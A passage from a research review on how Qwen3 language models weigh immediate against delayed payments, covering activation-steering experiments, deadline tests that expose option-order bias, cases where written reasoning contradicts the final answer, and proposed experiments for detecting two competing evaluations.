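Mráz and Shenk (2026) later extended the result to money and to a larger model in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They steered Qwen3-32B with a direction taken from general short-term and long-term answers, then asked it whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay of an hour to ten years.

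| Push at layer 40 | Later sum chosen | Later sum needed for each $1 now |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 36% | $8.34 |
| None | 55% | $2.67 |
| Towards the long term | 80% | $1.12 |

The last column is an average over all twelve delays. Pushing along random directions with the same strength had smaller effects, with no consistent relation to the direction of the push, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect. The study is not fully independent of the earlier one, because Shenk worked on both.

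Mráz and Shenk caution that the direction may capture a broader style of answer, because the long-term answers they used to find it also tend to be more abstract and to stress prevention. The direction also affects more than how the model values delayed money. In a test of travel planning, a moderate push towards the long term made the itineraries more sensible, while a push towards the short term made them worse.

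The sooner payment was always immediate, so the experiment can't detect a preference reversal. But the size of the effect at different delays gives a clue about what the steering changed. In the beta-delta model, the later sum that matches $1 now is

m = 1 / (β · δ^d)

This sum was typically about 5 times as large under the strongest short-term push as under the strongest long-term push, and more than 56 times as large at ten years. If steering changed only beta, the ratio would be the same at every delay, so the result looks more like a change in general patience than in present bias.

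### A deadline that only one option can meet

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models would respect a deadline. They gave 30 models the choice described earlier, between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, but now asked for the option with the greatest benefit within one, two or five years, by which time only the $20,000 would have arrived.

With a deadline that should have settled the question, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option between 47% and 53% of the time. This near-even split came from the order of the options, not from a balance between two evaluations. The model usually picked whichever option the prompt listed first, and when the researchers swapped the options, it kept its choice in at most 6% of cases. The size of the later reward made almost no difference. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year option 96% of the time and rarely changed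 its answer when the order changed.

Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models followed a rule, taking the early payment for any deadline under ten years, rather than working out which payment would arrive in time. But with these delivery dates, the rule and correct reasoning give the same answers. Moving the later payment to seven years would show which one a model used, because a model following the rule would still take the early $20,000 when the deadline was eight years away.

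A well-organised representation guarantees little about how a model will answer. The small model's activations represent deadlines in order, but when the deadline was two years away, its answer depended on which option the prompt listed first.

### Reasons that contradict the answer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also studied written reasoning, which might seem to show a conflict more directly than activations do. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, close relatives of the model they probed, reason briefly before answering "now" or "later" to items from the Kirby questionnaire. They again varied the later sum to find the switching point, where the answer changed.

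In the role of the heroin user, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It wrote "I would prefer $14 today", explained that the money would meet immediate needs, and then answered "later". On another item, it wrote that it preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days and answered "now". When the later sum rose to $925, it gave almost the same reasons for taking the $47 but answered "later".

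A loose link between the written reasons and the final word explains these examples more simply than a dual-self account, which might attribute the reasons to a short-run self and the final word to a long-run self. Qwen3-4B repeated stock phrases about immediate access and immediate needs across many items, but its final word could still depend on the sums in the prompt. In the first example, the later sum was 20 times as large as the immediate one, which is enough to justify waiting, whatever reasons the model wrote.

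A single evaluation can also explain why the $1 difference reversed the answer. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so a shift in the probability of "later" from 49.9% to 50.1% would be enough. Any chooser with a single evaluation has some amount at which its answer switches. A switching point near $925 is strange for a choice against $47, but a preference can be strange without conflicting with another.

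Reasoning also affected the two models differently. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B in its ordinary role had a switching point on 26 of the 27 items. With reasoning, it had one on only 10, and on many of the others it kept choosing "now" even when the later sum was 20 times as large. In the heroin role, the number of items with a switching point fell from 24 to 3. On one item the model chose $20 today over $400 in a week, and its entire reasoning was that it would prefer the $20 today. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as stronger present bias, although it shows only greater impatience.

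In Qwen3-8B, reasoning increased the number of items with a switching point, and in the heroin role it made the model choose to wait on most of the original questions. In the search for switching points, however, the median k in the heroin role was higher with reasoning (0.012) than without it (0.002), which suggests less patience, though these medians cover only 13 and 9 items. On one item, the model chose $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days and gave two opposing motives that belong to the character in the prompt, "buying drugs" and avoiding relapse.

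Rios-Sialer and colleagues give examples of mismatches between the model's reasons and its answers but don't report how often they occur. An experimenter could test whether the mismatches are related to temptation by offering a choice between $14 and $280, both paid today. If the reasons and the answer disagreed as often without a delay, the mismatch would be a general fault in the model's reasoning. Replacing the written reasons with an argument for waiting would also show how much the answer depends on the written reasons.

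### Looking for a second evaluation

The steering experiments can't show whether a model has one evaluation or two. Suppose its choice depends on the value of a plan minus the strength of a temptation. Steering would make the model more likely to wait if it raised the plan's value, weakened the temptation or did both. Both research teams built their steering directions from the contrast between long-term and short-term answers, so adding either direction might change both quantities.

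The closest thing to a search for separate evaluations is a comparison by Rios-Sialer and colleagues of the components that support each answer. The components with the most influence on the short-term answer were concentrated around layer 24, and those with the most influence on the long-term answer around layer 22, with only partial overlap. But a component can support one answer without ranking both options. The researchers estimated these influences without replacing any components, and no single component accounted for more than about 1% of the total.

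A long-run self that overrules an impulse might appear as a component that suppresses one of the answers. In the goal-classification task, the researchers looked for a component that suppressed the wrong answer but found many small contributions spread through the network instead. That task involved no temptation, so the result is weak evidence about self-control.

The Qwen3 experiments have therefore located a preference between the short and long term and shifted it in both directions, but they provide no evidence yet of two competing preferences. No one has examined the activations behind the contradictory reasoning either, since those examples come from different versions of the model.

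A direct test would offer a model $100 or, a month later, $110, and vary the date of the $100 from today to a year away. Researchers would look for one set of activations that tracks how soon the $100 arrives and another that tracks the gain from waiting, then alter each while holding the other fixed. Weakening the first set should make a present-biased model wait when the $100 is available today but have little effect when both payments are at least a year away, whereas a change in general patience would affect both choices.

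Researchers could usefully start with the copy of a model fine-tuned to be present-biased, proposed earlier for the commitment experiment, because its behaviour is known in advance. Even in this model, they might find only a single rule that adds value to any payment due today. A model with only that rule would reliably reverse its preferences without having an internal conflict.
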